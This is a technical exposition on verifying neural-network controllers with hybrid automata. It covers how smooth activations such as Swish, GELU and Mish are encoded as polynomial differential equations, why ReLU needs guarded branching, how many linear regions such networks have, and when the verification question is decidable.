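**Swish** is z·σ(z). The obvious encoding integrates the sigmoid for one unit of proxy time and then multiplies g by z in the reset. This puts a product of two variables into a reset that was linear before. One can avoid the product by integrating w = zg directly. Since z is constant, w′ = z · zg(1 − g), and this simplifies to

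w′ = w(z − w), with w(0) = z/2.

The starting value now depends linearly on z, so the reset into the layer can set it to half the sum of the weighted inputs and the bias. At t = 1, w is z·σ(z). Swish therefore needs no more variables than the sigmoid, and its equation is quadratic, while the sigmoid's is cubic. Some versions of Swish use z·σ(βz) with a trained constant β, which only changes the equation to w′ = βw(z − w).

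**GELU** is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No formula in exponentials, logarithms and the like expresses Φ, so it lies outside the class that Liu and colleagues treat. Their procedure works anyway, because the derivative of Φ is the bell curve φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and the derivative of φ is −xφ(x). Writing F for Φ(tz) and f for φ(tz), one gets

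F′ = zf, f′ = −tz²f, with F(0) = 0.5 and f(0) = 1/√(2π).

The output is zF at t = 1. As with Swish, integrating w = zF instead of F keeps the product out of the reset. The first equation becomes w′ = z²f with w(0) = z/2. For z = 1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.841. Some software approximates Φ with a formula that contains tanh, which gives a slightly different function, so a proof should use the version the controller runs.

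Compositions can also be written as differential equations. **Mish** is z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)), which applies tanh to softplus and multiplies the result by z. If s is the softplus term and m = z·tanh(s), the chain rule gives m′ = g(z² − m²), where g is the sigmoid. Since s does not appear in this equation, g is the only helper needed. The starting value of m is 0.6z because tanh(ln 2) is exactly 0.6.

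The table counts the variables that the automaton needs for each neuron, including the pre-activation z. All neurons share the proxy time t.

| Activation | Equations along proxy time | Starting values | Variables per neuron | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | g′ = zg(1 − g) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanh | g′ = z(1 − g²) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Swish | w′ = w(z − w) | z/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Softplus | s′ = zg, g′ = zg(1 − g) | ln 2, 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
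| Mish | m′ = g(z² − m²), g′ = zg(1 − g) | 0.6z, 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| GELU | w′ = z²f, f′ = −tz²f | z/2, 1/√(2π) | 3 | 4 |
| Arctan | y′ = zh, h′ = −2tz²h² | 0, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| ELU | no single system | – | – | – |

With layers of 128 neurons and one output, a Swish network has 258 variables, the same as a sigmoid network, while softplus, Mish and GELU networks have 386.

Two of the starting values, ln 2 and 1/√(2π), are irrational, so a computer cannot store them exactly. The reset can instead assign a tiny interval around each value, as the train's reset chose from a range of track lengths. This reduces accuracy a little but keeps the proof sound.

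The choice of helper variables also affects accuracy. Softplus can be built from e^(tz) and 1/(1 + e^(tz)) instead of the sigmoid, but at z = 20 the exponential reaches about 485 million, so even a small relative error in its enclosure is a large absolute error. The sigmoid avoids this problem because it stays between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues measure how hard a function is to generate by how much the variables grow, and the variables in a system of polynomial differential equations can grow as fast as any tower of exponentials.

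### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Ivanov and colleagues describe Verisig's scope as networks with "smooth activations". For the construction that integrates the neurons, smoothness in the usual mathematical sense is not enough. Four properties matter, and each is strictly stronger than the one before it:

- A function is differentiable if it has a slope at every point.
- It is infinitely differentiable, or smooth, if its slope also has a slope at every point, and so on without end.
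- It is analytic if, around every point, its Taylor series converges to the function itself on some interval.
- It is generable if it is one component of the solution of finitely many polynomial differential equations.

The term "generable" comes from the theory of analogue computers. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised machine made of units that add, multiply, integrate and supply constants. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, recount that his main claim took several decades of corrections to make precise. The corrected result they give is that the functions such a machine generates are exactly the components of solutions of y′ = p(y), where p is a list of polynomials.

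Every generable function on the whole real line meets the closure condition. If y′(x) = p(y(x)), then the quantities y(tz) obey dy/dt = z · p(y), starting at the constants y(0) when t = 0 and reaching y(z) when t = 1. Bournez and colleagues prove that sums, products and compositions of generable functions are generable, and so is 1/f if f is never zero. A differential equation with generable functions on its right-hand side also has generable solutions. A whole network of sigmoid, Swish or GELU neurons is therefore a generable function of its inputs.

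Bournez and colleagues also prove that every generable function is analytic. If y′ is a polynomial in y, so is every higher derivative. They show that near any given point, the n-th derivative grows no faster than n! times the n-th power of a constant, which makes the Taylor series converge to the function. *A Universal Ordinary Differential Equation* (2017) calls the result nontrivial.

Some analytic functions do not satisfy any polynomial equation in x, the function and its derivatives. Hölder proved this for the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and is analytic for positive x. Shannon's machine therefore cannot generate the Gamma function, and it cannot generate Riemann's zeta function either. All the usual activation functions that are analytic do satisfy such an equation.

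A smooth function may not be analytic, which is easier to overlook. The function that equals e^(−1/z) for positive z and 0 otherwise has derivatives of every order, and they are all zero at z = 0. Its Taylor series there is therefore zero, but the function is positive for every z > 0, so it is not analytic at 0. An engineer might well choose such a function to join a perfectly flat region to a rising one without a corner, but the construction could not handle it.

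### ELU

The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals z for z ≥ 0 and α(e^z − 1) for z < 0. With α = 1, the two pieces meet at z = 0 with the same slope, 1, so the function is differentiable everywhere. However, its second derivative tends to 1 as z approaches 0 from the left and is 0 on the right, so ELU is not twice differentiable at 0 and is therefore neither smooth nor analytic. With any other positive α, the slopes differ at 0, so ELU is not even once differentiable there. Softsign, z/(1 + |z|), is also differentiable everywhere but not twice differentiable at 0, where its second derivative jumps from 2 to −2.

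Ruling out ELU takes one more step. For any fixed z, ELU(tz) is either tz or e^(tz) − 1 for the whole unit of proxy time, and each of these solves a simple polynomial differential equation. But the closure condition requires one system that works for all z. The automaton stores z as a variable with z′ = 0, so z is one of the system's starting values. Solutions of polynomial differential equations depend analytically on their starting values, so the value the system reaches at t = 1 is an analytic function of z, whatever helpers are chosen. ELU is not analytic, so no such system can compute it for all z.

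A hybrid automaton can still represent ELU by switching between two flows. A neuron with z ≥ 0 follows w′ = z, one with z < 0 follows w′ = z(w + 1), and both start at w = 0. The jump into the layer selects the flow by the sign of z. If the range of z lies on one side of zero, switching adds almost no computation. If the range contains zero, the tool has to follow both flows, so a layer with 16 such neurons can have up to 2^16, or 65,536, combinations of flows.

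Ulmann and colleagues describe a more permissive notion, under which a system of polynomial equations computes a function if it converges to the right value as it runs. The input is a starting value, as z is in Verisig. The Gamma function is computable in this sense, and so is ELU on any bounded interval. But a verification run has to stop at a finite time, when the value is still slightly wrong, so a proof would need a bound on the remaining error.

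### Convolutional, residual and recurrent networks

Ivanov and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their technique "applies to all common classes such as convolutional, residual or recurrent" networks, but they gave no construction. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that the framework could accommodate these classes. The technique does apply to the basic form of each class, though some require more work than others.

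A convolutional layer fits without any change. Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, is linear and can be combined with the next layer's weights. The obstacle is the number of variables. Eight filters applied at every position of a 64 × 64 image produce 32,768 neurons and thus 65,536 variables, while the 2019 paper describes Flow* as efficient for a few hundred. In the journal article, Ivanov and colleagues give convolutional networks as a main reason to improve scalability.

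A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, or carries a value past several layers and adds it later. Each jump overwrites the previous layer's outputs, so the automaton has to save them first in N extra variables r, with r′ = 0. The jump into the block sets r := g, and the jump out of it sets z := W(g + r) + b instead of z := Wg + b. The resets stay linear and the conversion stays exact. If several connections overlap, each needs its own set of saved values.

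A **recurrent** network carries information from one measurement to the next. In the simplest kind, the hidden layer computes a(Wy + Um + b), where y is the new measurement and m is the layer's output from the previous control period. The automaton keeps m constant while the plant moves and uses it in the next jump into the network. The initial set must also specify the starting value of m, usually zero. Because m is part of the closed loop's state, errors in its enclosure carry over from period to period, as do errors in the car's position and velocity.

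The widely used long short-term memory network (LSTM) needs a more complex encoding. Its sigmoid gates multiply other values, so products of variables enter the resets. It also applies a tanh to the updated memory, which is known only after the gates have been computed, so each reading takes two integrating modes. A straightforward encoding uses about ten variables per unit, eight for the three gates and the candidate value and two for the values the unit stores. These operations are all still polynomial or generable, so the LSTM fits in principle.

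### Where switching comes back

Many convolutional networks use **max-pooling**, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The maximum of two numbers x and y has a corner wherever x = y, so it is not analytic. The automaton has to branch, with one jump for each value in the window and a guard requiring that value to be the largest. A window of four values gives up to four branches, and ten such windows give up to 4^10, or about a million. A window adds branches only if the enclosures do not determine which value is largest, but with uncertain inputs there may be many such windows.

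Generable functions can approximate the maximum of two numbers x and y. Bournez and colleagues construct an approximation whose error is at most e^(−μ) unless x and y are less than 1/λ apart, and the user can make μ and λ as large as desired. A proof about a network that uses this approximation covers the original network only if it also bounds the error everywhere, including where x and y are nearly equal.

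Controllers that choose from a list of actions are harder to convert. The quadrotor in Ivanov and colleagues' study sets its pitch, roll and thrust each to one of two extremes, giving eight possible actions. Its network has eight linear outputs, one per action, and a classifier of this kind selects the action with the largest output. The network uses tanh neurons and converts exactly, but the selection is not even continuous. If two outputs are almost equal, a tiny change in the quadrotor's position can reverse its roll command.

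A softmax layer would not have this problem. It turns the outputs z_1, …, z_N into positive numbers that add up to 1, and along proxy time these numbers obey

s_j′ = s_j(z_j − z_1s_1 − … − z_Ns_N), with s_j(0) = 1/N.

Softmax can be written as a closed polynomial system, although each neuron's equation contains the outputs of all the others. But a controller that computes softmax and then takes the action with the largest value still switches between actions at the last step.

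The quadrotor's automaton therefore needs a separate jump for each action, and whenever the enclosure of the outputs does not show which output is largest, Flow* has to follow every action whose output might be. In the worst case, all eight actions remain possible at each of the scenario's 30 control steps, which gives 8^30 paths, more than 10^27. The actual number depends on how often the enclosure crosses a boundary between two actions. Ivanov and colleagues suggest reducing the work by skipping states that an earlier path has already covered, since the quadrotor's future depends only on its current state.

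## Why ReLU does not fit

The quadrotor's controller switches between whole actions at its output, while a ReLU network also switches internally, where each neuron's input crosses zero. In their journal article, Ivanov and colleagues call ReLU arguably the most common activation function, yet Verisig does not accept it. As long as each layer is a single smooth mode, no differential equation can reproduce ReLU exactly. A hybrid automaton can still do so, but it has to branch at each neuron's switching point.

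### The same trick on ReLU

The sigmoid's proxy was σ(tz), so the natural proxy for ReLU is max(0, tz). Since t is never negative, it can be taken out of the maximum, which gives g(t, z) = t · max(0, z) and therefore

dg/dt = max(0, z), with g(0) = 0.

For any fixed z, the right-hand side is constant, so the equation has exactly one solution, a straight line from 0 to ReLU(z). The problem is that the right-hand side is the function the equation was supposed to replace. To integrate it over a range of pre-activations that contains zero, Flow* would first have to enclose max(0, z) on that range.

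Eliminating the maximum from the equation leaves the neuron's output undetermined. Since g/t = max(0, z), g also satisfies g′ = g/t, which contains no maximum. But for any constant c, the line g = ct satisfies this equation and starts at 0. The right-hand side is also undefined at t = 0.

### What a single smooth mode can compute

Perhaps a cleverer equation with more helper variables would work. A short proof rules this out. Suppose a mode computes an activation function a with variables w = (w_1, …, w_m) that obey

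w′ = f(w, z, t), w(0) = q(z), w_1(1) = a(z),

and suppose that four premises hold for all z in some interval around 0:

1. There is one mode, so the same f applies to every z.
2. The running time is fixed at one unit.
3. The starting values q(z) are continuously differentiable, meaning that they have a slope at every z and the slope has no jumps.
4. The vector field f is continuously differentiable in all its arguments.

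Then a is continuously differentiable on that interval too.

To see why, take premises 1 and 4 first. A continuously differentiable f is locally Lipschitz, so for each z the equation has exactly one solution, w(t, z). Now compare two runs whose pre-activations differ slightly. Let s be the difference between their values of w, divided by the difference in z, in the limit of ever closer runs. In other words, s is the derivative of w with respect to z. A standard theorem on differential equations guarantees that this derivative exists and that one can find its equation by differentiating the original one:

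s′ = (∂f/∂w) · s + ∂f/∂z, with s(0) = q′(z).

This equation is linear in s. Its coefficients vary continuously with z (premise 4), and so does its starting value (premise 3). The solution of a linear equation depends continuously on both, so s at t = 1 is a continuous function of z. Every run is read off at t = 1 (premise 2), so the first component of s at that time is the slope of a, which therefore exists and has no jumps.

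For the sigmoid, the equation is s′ = z(1 − 2g)s + g(1 − g), with s(0) = 0. At z = 0, g stays at 0.5, so s′ is 0.25 throughout and s ends at 0.25, which is the slope of the sigmoid at zero.

ReLU has slope 0 for every negative z and slope 1 for every positive z. A continuous slope would have to equal both 0 and 1 at z = 0. So no mode that meets the four premises computes ReLU on a range with zero in its interior.

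The proof holds however many helper variables there are and however complex f is. Running several modes in a fixed sequence does not help either, because each mode turns continuously differentiable starting values into continuously differentiable end values, and linear resets preserve this property. The problem does not arise if the range of z lies entirely on one side of zero, because ReLU then reduces to a single linear function, either z or 0.

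### Which premise each escape gives up

Each exact way of computing ReLU has to break at least one of the premises.

The equation g′ = max(0, z) breaks premise 4. Its right-hand side is Lipschitz, which guarantees a unique solution, but its corner at z = 0 carries over to the end value. Alternatively, the reset can set g := max(0, z) and g can then be held constant, but this breaks premise 3 and moves the maximum into the jump.

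An automaton can compute ReLU exactly if its running time is allowed to vary. The variable g starts at 0 and rises with g′ = 1, and the automaton leaves the mode as soon as g ≥ z. If z is negative or zero, it leaves immediately with g = 0; otherwise it leaves when g reaches z. The invariant g(g − z) ≤ 0 forces it to leave at exactly that moment. The flow, exit condition and invariant are all polynomial. But the running time is now max(0, z), so the neurons of a layer finish at different times and each needs its own mode. If the range of z contains zero, Flow* also has to separate the runs that leave immediately from those that stay.

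A smooth equation can also produce ReLU if its running time is unlimited. The equation for Swish was w′ = w(z − w), with w(0) = z/2. If w starts at 1 instead, it tends to z for positive z and to 0 for all other z, which is ReLU. At any finite time, however, w is still a smooth function of z. At z = 0 it equals 1/(1 + t), so the error there is still 0.01 after 99 units of proxy time.

ELU shows how much the proof depends on premise 4. With α = 1, ELU has a continuous slope, so the proof does not exclude it. No proof from these premises could, because w′ = ELU(z) with w(0) = 0 meets all four and gives ELU at t = 1, although this equation is as circular as the ReLU one. The theorem also holds for higher derivatives, so if f and q are twice continuously differentiable, the end value is too. This excludes ELU, whose second derivative jumps at zero. The discussion of ELU therefore did not need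 to assume analytic vector fields. That assumption is needed only to exclude smooth functions that are not analytic, such as e^(−1/z) continued by 0 for z ≤ 0. In practice, the weaker assumption makes no difference to ELU, since polynomials are analytic.

### ReLU with guards

The remaining premise is the single mode, and hybrid automata exist precisely to do without it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the exact condition for one ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. With g as the neuron's output, they are

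g = 0 and z ≤ 0, or g = z and z ≥ 0.

Each case of ReLU becomes a jump. One has the guard z ≤ 0 and the reset g := 0, and the other has the guard z ≥ 0 and the reset g := z. Both guards hold at z = 0, but both resets set g to 0 there, so the overlap adds no behaviour.

Neither jump requires integration. An automaton can process the neurons of a layer one after another, using a mode for each neuron that contains its two jumps and must be left at once, like the mode q_0 of the sigmoid automaton. After the last neuron, another reset computes the next layer's pre-activations. Because each output can overwrite its own pre-activation, the automaton needs only one variable per neuron in the widest layer, plus the command u and a clock. For layers of 128 neurons, this is 130 variables, about half of the 258 that the sigmoid automaton needs.

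For a single input, the automaton's run passes through exactly the values that the network computes, so a ReLU network is equivalent to a hybrid automaton in the same strict sense as a sigmoid network. However, the automaton does not represent each layer with a single smooth mode.

Take the small network with two hidden neurons and replace its sigmoids with ReLUs:

u = 3 · max(0, 0.3y_1 + 0.2y_2 + 0.1) + 5 · max(0, 0.1y_1 + 0.5y_2 + 0.2).

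For y_1 in [2, 3] and y_2 in [1, 2], both pre-activations are positive, so only one branch is possible and the network reduces to u = 1.4y_1 + 3.1y_2 + 1.3, which ranges from 7.2 to 11.7. A tool can compute this range exactly, whereas the sigmoid version required an integration with a remainder. On a larger input set that includes negative values, all four sign patterns can occur. If only the first neuron is active, u = 0.9y_1 + 0.6y_2 + 0.3. If only the second is active, u = 0.5y_1 + 2.5y_2 + 1. If neither is active, u = 0.

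*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states the general result as a theorem: each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a polyhedron (a region bounded by flat faces) on which the output is an affine function of the input (a linear map plus a constant). The graph of the network is the union of these affine pieces, so the network is a piecewise affine function.

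In the closed loop, branching occurs only where the enclosure crosses a corner. The neuron in the braking car's network has the pre-activation z = 0.05s + 0.1v − 2. Over the car's initial set, with positions from 0 to 1 metre and velocities from 9 to 11 m/s, z lies between −1.1 and −0.85, so the neuron is inactive throughout the set. At 10 m/s, the neuron becomes active at 20 metres. If the enclosure at that speed covers positions from 19 to 21 metres at a reading, the tool must split it at 20 metres and continue with an output of 0 for the part before that point and z for the part beyond it.

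### How many branches there can be

A layer with N neurons has 2^N sign patterns, or 1,048,576 for 20 neurons. Processing the neurons one at a time keeps the automaton small, with 40 jumps for a 20-neuron layer, but there are still 2^20 paths through those jumps.

Most of these paths are impossible if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron of the first layer draws a straight line across the input plane and is active on one side of it. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so it passes through at most k existing regions and cuts each of them in two. Twenty lines therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. The general formula, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) takes from the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky, is

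C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

for N neurons and n inputs, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of N. With five inputs, 20 neurons can produce 21,700 regions. With 20 inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible.

Each further layer cuts the existing regions again, so two layers of 20 neurons on two inputs can produce at most 211 · 211, or 44,521, regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tightens this bound by considering the dimension of the first layer's output on each region. If only one neuron of the first layer is active in a region, the layer's outputs for that region all lie on a line. The next 20 neurons can cut that line in at most 20 places, so they divide the region into at most 21 pieces instead of 211.

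Actual networks usually have far fewer regions than these limits allow. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network has an upper bound that does not depend on depth, although specially constructed deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones of the same size. The theorem covers networks before training, so it does not bound the number of regions in a particular trained controller. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, cite N^n as a better empirical estimate than 2^N, where N now counts all hidden neurons. This helps only when n, the number of inputs, is small. For a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons and 21 inputs, the size of one of the racing car's controllers, the estimate is 128^21, which is larger than 2^128.

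A verification tool needs only the regions of the network that the current enclosure touches. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* first computes bounds on every pre-activation and fixes each neuron as active or inactive if its lower and upper bounds have the same sign. If k neurons remain undecided, at most 2^k activation patterns are left. The size of the initial set therefore matters as much as the size of the network, and splitting that set reduces both overapproximation and branching.

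The closed loop repeats the whole process at every reading. If each piece of the enclosure could split into 211 parts at each of 20 readings, there would be 211^20 paths, more than 10^46. The count is far lower for the braking car with a single relevant corner. If the set of cars is 2 metres long and every car drives at 10 m/s, the set moves 5 metres between readings and can straddle the 20-metre mark at most once, so the computation ends with at most two pieces.

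How close a particular controller comes to either of these extremes depends on how often its reachable set meets a corner. For a linear plant in discrete time, K control steps combine into one ReLU network with K times as many neurons and the same number of inputs. If the N^n estimate carried over to such networks, 20 steps with 20 neurons per step and two state variables would give about 400², or 160,000 pieces. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that the number of pieces need not multiply by a constant factor at every step.

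*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) computes such sets exactly for ReLU controllers and piecewise-linear plants, as unions of bounded polyhedra. According to the paper, this computation becomes intractable over long time intervals. To avoid this, the paper replaces the polyhedra at each step with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all, but the result is then only an overapproximation.

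### Published encodings and their sizes

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) gives the most explicit translation of ReLU networks into hybrid automata. It trains a ReLU network to approximate the plant's equations of motion, not to control the plant, and uses a solver to prove a bound ε on the error everywhere in the region of interest. The model is x′ = N(x) + d, where N is the network and d is a disturbance no larger than ε. Since the disturbance covers the error, a safety proof for this model also holds for the original plant.

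The translation gives each sign pattern C its own mode. The mode's invariant is the polyhedron on which the pattern occurs, and its flow is x′ = A_C x + b_C + d, where the matrix A_C and vector b_C follow from the weights of the active neurons. Jumps leave the state x unchanged and connect modes whose polyhedra touch. Each jump's guard is the invariant of the mode it enters.

Checking every activation pattern of a network with H hidden neurons would take 2^H linear programs, one for each candidate polyhedron. Abate and colleagues instead search a tree, testing one neuron at a time to see whether its boundary cuts the current polyhedron. If it does, they search both sides. Otherwise, they fix the neuron as active or inactive. This rules out most of the 2^H combinations without checking them.

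Vincent and Schwager's algorithm instead moves from one region to the next. It starts in one polyhedron, finds its faces with linear programs, and crosses each face into the neighbouring polyhedron by switching the neurons whose boundary lies there. It can report an unsafe region as soon as it finds one. Their largest example is TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images. The closed loop is a piecewise-affine system with about 100,000 regions, which they describe as two orders of magnitude more than other approaches had handled. They also say that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have between 100,000 and a million regions in a given input set, and that nobody has shown how to predict the number accurately without enumerating the regions.

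*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) enumerates regions in parallel and reports running more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. Its ReLU network is a Lyapunov function, so again it is not the controller. A Lyapunov function is a kind of energy that must fall along every motion of the plant, which proves that the plant settles at its equilibrium. The network's slope is constant within each region, which makes this condition easier to check against the exact nonlinear dynamics. However, the method assumes that the closed-loop dynamics are continuously differentiable, and a ReLU controller acting in continuous time generally violates this assumption.

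The regions in these examples are few compared with the possible patterns:

| Source | What the network represents | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Modes or regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | Water tank | 12 | 4,096 | 6 |
| Abate and colleagues | Steam governor | 12 | 4,096 | 29 |
| Abate and colleagues | Jet engine | 26 | 67,108,864 | 8 |
| Abate and colleagues | Plant with an exponential term | 28 | 268,435,456 | 12 |
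| Abate and colleagues | Non-Lipschitz plant 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 |
| Abate and colleagues | Non-Lipschitz plant 2 | 22 | 4,194,304 | 32 |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Candidate Lyapunov function | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| Vincent and Schwager | Random network with two inputs | 20 | 1,048,576 | 166 |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of the number of modes. Of two networks with 12 neurons, one has almost five times as many modes as the other, and the largest network in the table has fewer modes than a network less than half its size.

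Abate and colleagues verified each of their six plants in 19 to 308 seconds, including the time to train and certify the network. They used SpaceEx, a tool specialised in linear hybrid automata. Flow* could process the same automata in principle, but they report that in practice it has trouble with the number of modes. They also note that modern hybrid-automaton tools are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes. A ReLU network with a few hundred modes would therefore be hard for Flow*, the tool Verisig runs on, even though the conversion is exact.

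A follow-up, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), also considers networks with nonlinear activations. Such a network does not divide the state space, so the modes do not multiply, but its flow is no longer affine. Choosing between Verisig's sigmoid layers and a guarded ReLU encoding involves the same trade-off.

Another exact encoding leaves the regions implicit. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) writes a ReLU controller as an affine function of the state with additional binary variables, which indicate whether each neuron is active. The review *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) states that mixed-integer linear programs can model both ReLU controllers and piecewise-affine plants exactly. The size of the encoding grows only linearly with the number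 of neurons, but in the worst case the solver still has to search through the activation patterns.

### The criticism by Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe

In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) credit Verisig with preserving the dependencies between variables, but point out that it does not apply to the common ReLU activation functions and that the dimension of its automaton scales with the number of neurons.

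ReLU does not fit Verisig's construction because each layer runs in one mode for one unit of proxy time, with polynomial equations, and so cannot compute ReLU's corner. Other hybrid automata can represent ReLU exactly with two guards per neuron, but whether this is practical depends on the number of branches. A small controller with a few inputs and a narrow initial set may produce very few. For a network with hundreds of neurons and a wide initial set, the figures from Vincent and Schwager suggest that there may be far too many for Flow*.

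The dimension of the automaton grows only with the width of the widest layer, because all layers share the same variables. This still limits how wide a layer can be. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 2,002 variables, far more than the few hundred for which Ivanov and colleagues considered Flow* efficient.

This growth, however, comes from how the automaton computes the network, and other encodings avoid it. In the automata of Abate and colleagues, each mode combines the neurons into one affine map of the plant's state, so the neurons are not variables, but the number of modes grows instead. A sigmoid network has no affine pieces to combine, but a tool can approximate its neurons directly with Taylor models and skip the integration. Ivanov and colleagues introduced that method in their journal article before Schilling and colleagues published their criticism, though it too applied only to smooth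 activation functions.

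## Whether the verification question can be decided at all

When Flow* returns Unknown, a shorter time step or a smaller initial set may give a definite answer. A better tool might always reach one, but only if the verification question is decidable. A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every system in the class and always finishes, however long it takes.

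Verifying a neural-network controller can involve two questions: whether the network satisfies an input-output property, which involves only a single pass through it, and whether the closed loop stays safe over time.

### A sigmoid network as a formula

Take the network with two hidden neurons again, and suppose its output must never exceed 6.5. For a single pass, this means that the following holds for all real values of the variables:

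if 2 ≤ y_1 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y_2 ≤ 2,

and g_1 · (1 + e^(−0.3y_1 − 0.2y_2 − 0.1)) = 1,

and g_2 · (1 + e^(−0.1y_1 − 0.5y_2 − 0.2)) = 1,

and u = 3g_1 + 5g_2,

then u ≤ 6.5.

The statement is true, because u peaks at about 6.494.

Without the exponentials, this would be a formula of real arithmetic. Such formulas combine polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and their coefficients are integers (multiplying by a common denominator removes fractions). Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all of them. It eliminates the quantified variables one at a time, for example by replacing "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with "b² − 4c ≥ 0". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that eliminating quantifiers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear formulas.

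Tarski also asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable when formulas may contain the exponential function. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), the answer is still unknown. Ivanov and colleagues prove that verifying a single pass through a sigmoid network with rational parameters and any number of layers reduces to deciding such a formula, provided that the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs are formulas of real arithmetic. Verifying a single pass is therefore decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

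That answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory. The conjecture applies to any n complex numbers z_1, …, z_n that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only if every multiple is zero. It states that at least n of the 2n numbers z_1, …, z_n, e^(z_1), …, e^(z_n) are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

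Schanuel's conjecture matters here because an algorithm has to recognise when two expressions are exactly equal. If they differ, computing enough digits will eventually show it, but no number of digits proves that they are equal. The conjecture limits which exact equalities can hold between exponentials, and Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it implies a decision procedure for real arithmetic with exponentials. A proof of the conjecture seems far off, because it would imply that e + π is irrational, and nobody has proved even that.

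Deciding sigmoid networks might still be easier than answering Tarski's question. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show that it is not easier for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth activation function, NLReLU(z) = ln(max(0, z) + 1). For these networks, verification is decidable exactly if real arithmetic with exponentials is. The key step recovers the logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

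ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Logarithms then give multiplication, because ab = c is equivalent to ln a + ln b = ln c for positive numbers. The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues name its removal as future work. For networks with only sigmoid neurons, their theorem thus leaves open whether an easier route exists.

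*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) studies a related problem, deciding whether some choice of weights brings a network's training error below a threshold. It proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks exactly if the existential part of exponential arithmetic is decidable, and that it is undecidable for networks with sine activations.

### One hidden layer

For networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues avoid the conjecture by changing variables. The first neuron of the example shows how. Its weights, 0.3 and 0.2, have the common denominator 10, so the new variables are

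x_1 = e^(−y_1/10) and x_2 = e^(−y_2/10).

Then e^(−0.3y_1) is x_1³ and e^(−0.2y_2) is x_2², and the neuron's equation becomes

g_1 · (1 + e^(−0.1) · x_1³ · x_2²) = 1.

This is a polynomial equation, apart from the constant e^(−0.1). The input intervals change too. Since y_1 lies between 2 and 3, x_1 lies between e^(−0.3) and e^(−0.2), or about 0.741 and 0.819. If a weight were negative, the equation would contain a negative power of x_1, so we would add a variable w with w · x_1 = 1 and use powers of w instead.

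The method works because the inputs appear only in exponents and in their own interval bounds. In a second hidden layer, g_1 would appear in an exponent. Replacing e^(−g_1) with a new variable would remove that exponential but lose the new variable's connection to g_1, which still appears in the first layer's equation.

A property that combines inputs and outputs causes the same difficulty. If the braking car has position s and velocity v and holds the command u for T seconds, its next position is s + vT + uT²/2. Both s and v are inputs of the network, and here they appear outside any exponent. The theorem therefore does not cover even one control period of the closed loop.

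### Which networks meet the theorem's conditions

The formula still contains constants such as e^(−0.1), and real arithmetic allows only integer coefficients. The theorem therefore requires e^b to be rational for every hidden bias b. It also requires e^(α/d) to be rational for every endpoint α of an input interval, where d is the common denominator of the weights.

In the 2019 paper, Ivanov and colleagues also require all the network's parameters to be rational. The two requirements conflict, because e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational. Taken literally, the theorem covers only networks whose hidden biases are all zero. The 2021 journal version has the same conflict.

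The 2018 preprint by Ivanov and colleagues requires only the first-layer weights to be rational, and this version of the condition can be satisfied. The hidden biases must then be logarithms of rational numbers, and the interval endpoints must be d times such logarithms. The proof treats the output layer as a formula of real arithmetic, so the output weights and biases should also be rational.

The papers contain two replies to the objection that real networks do not meet these conditions. In 2018 and 2019, Ivanov and colleagues pointed out that a network can be made to meet them by changing its weights by arbitrarily small amounts. The example's bias of 0.1 could become ln 1.105, or about 0.09985. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so this changes the neuron's output by less than 0.00004. But a proof about the altered network covers the original only if the property holds by a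 wide enough margin.

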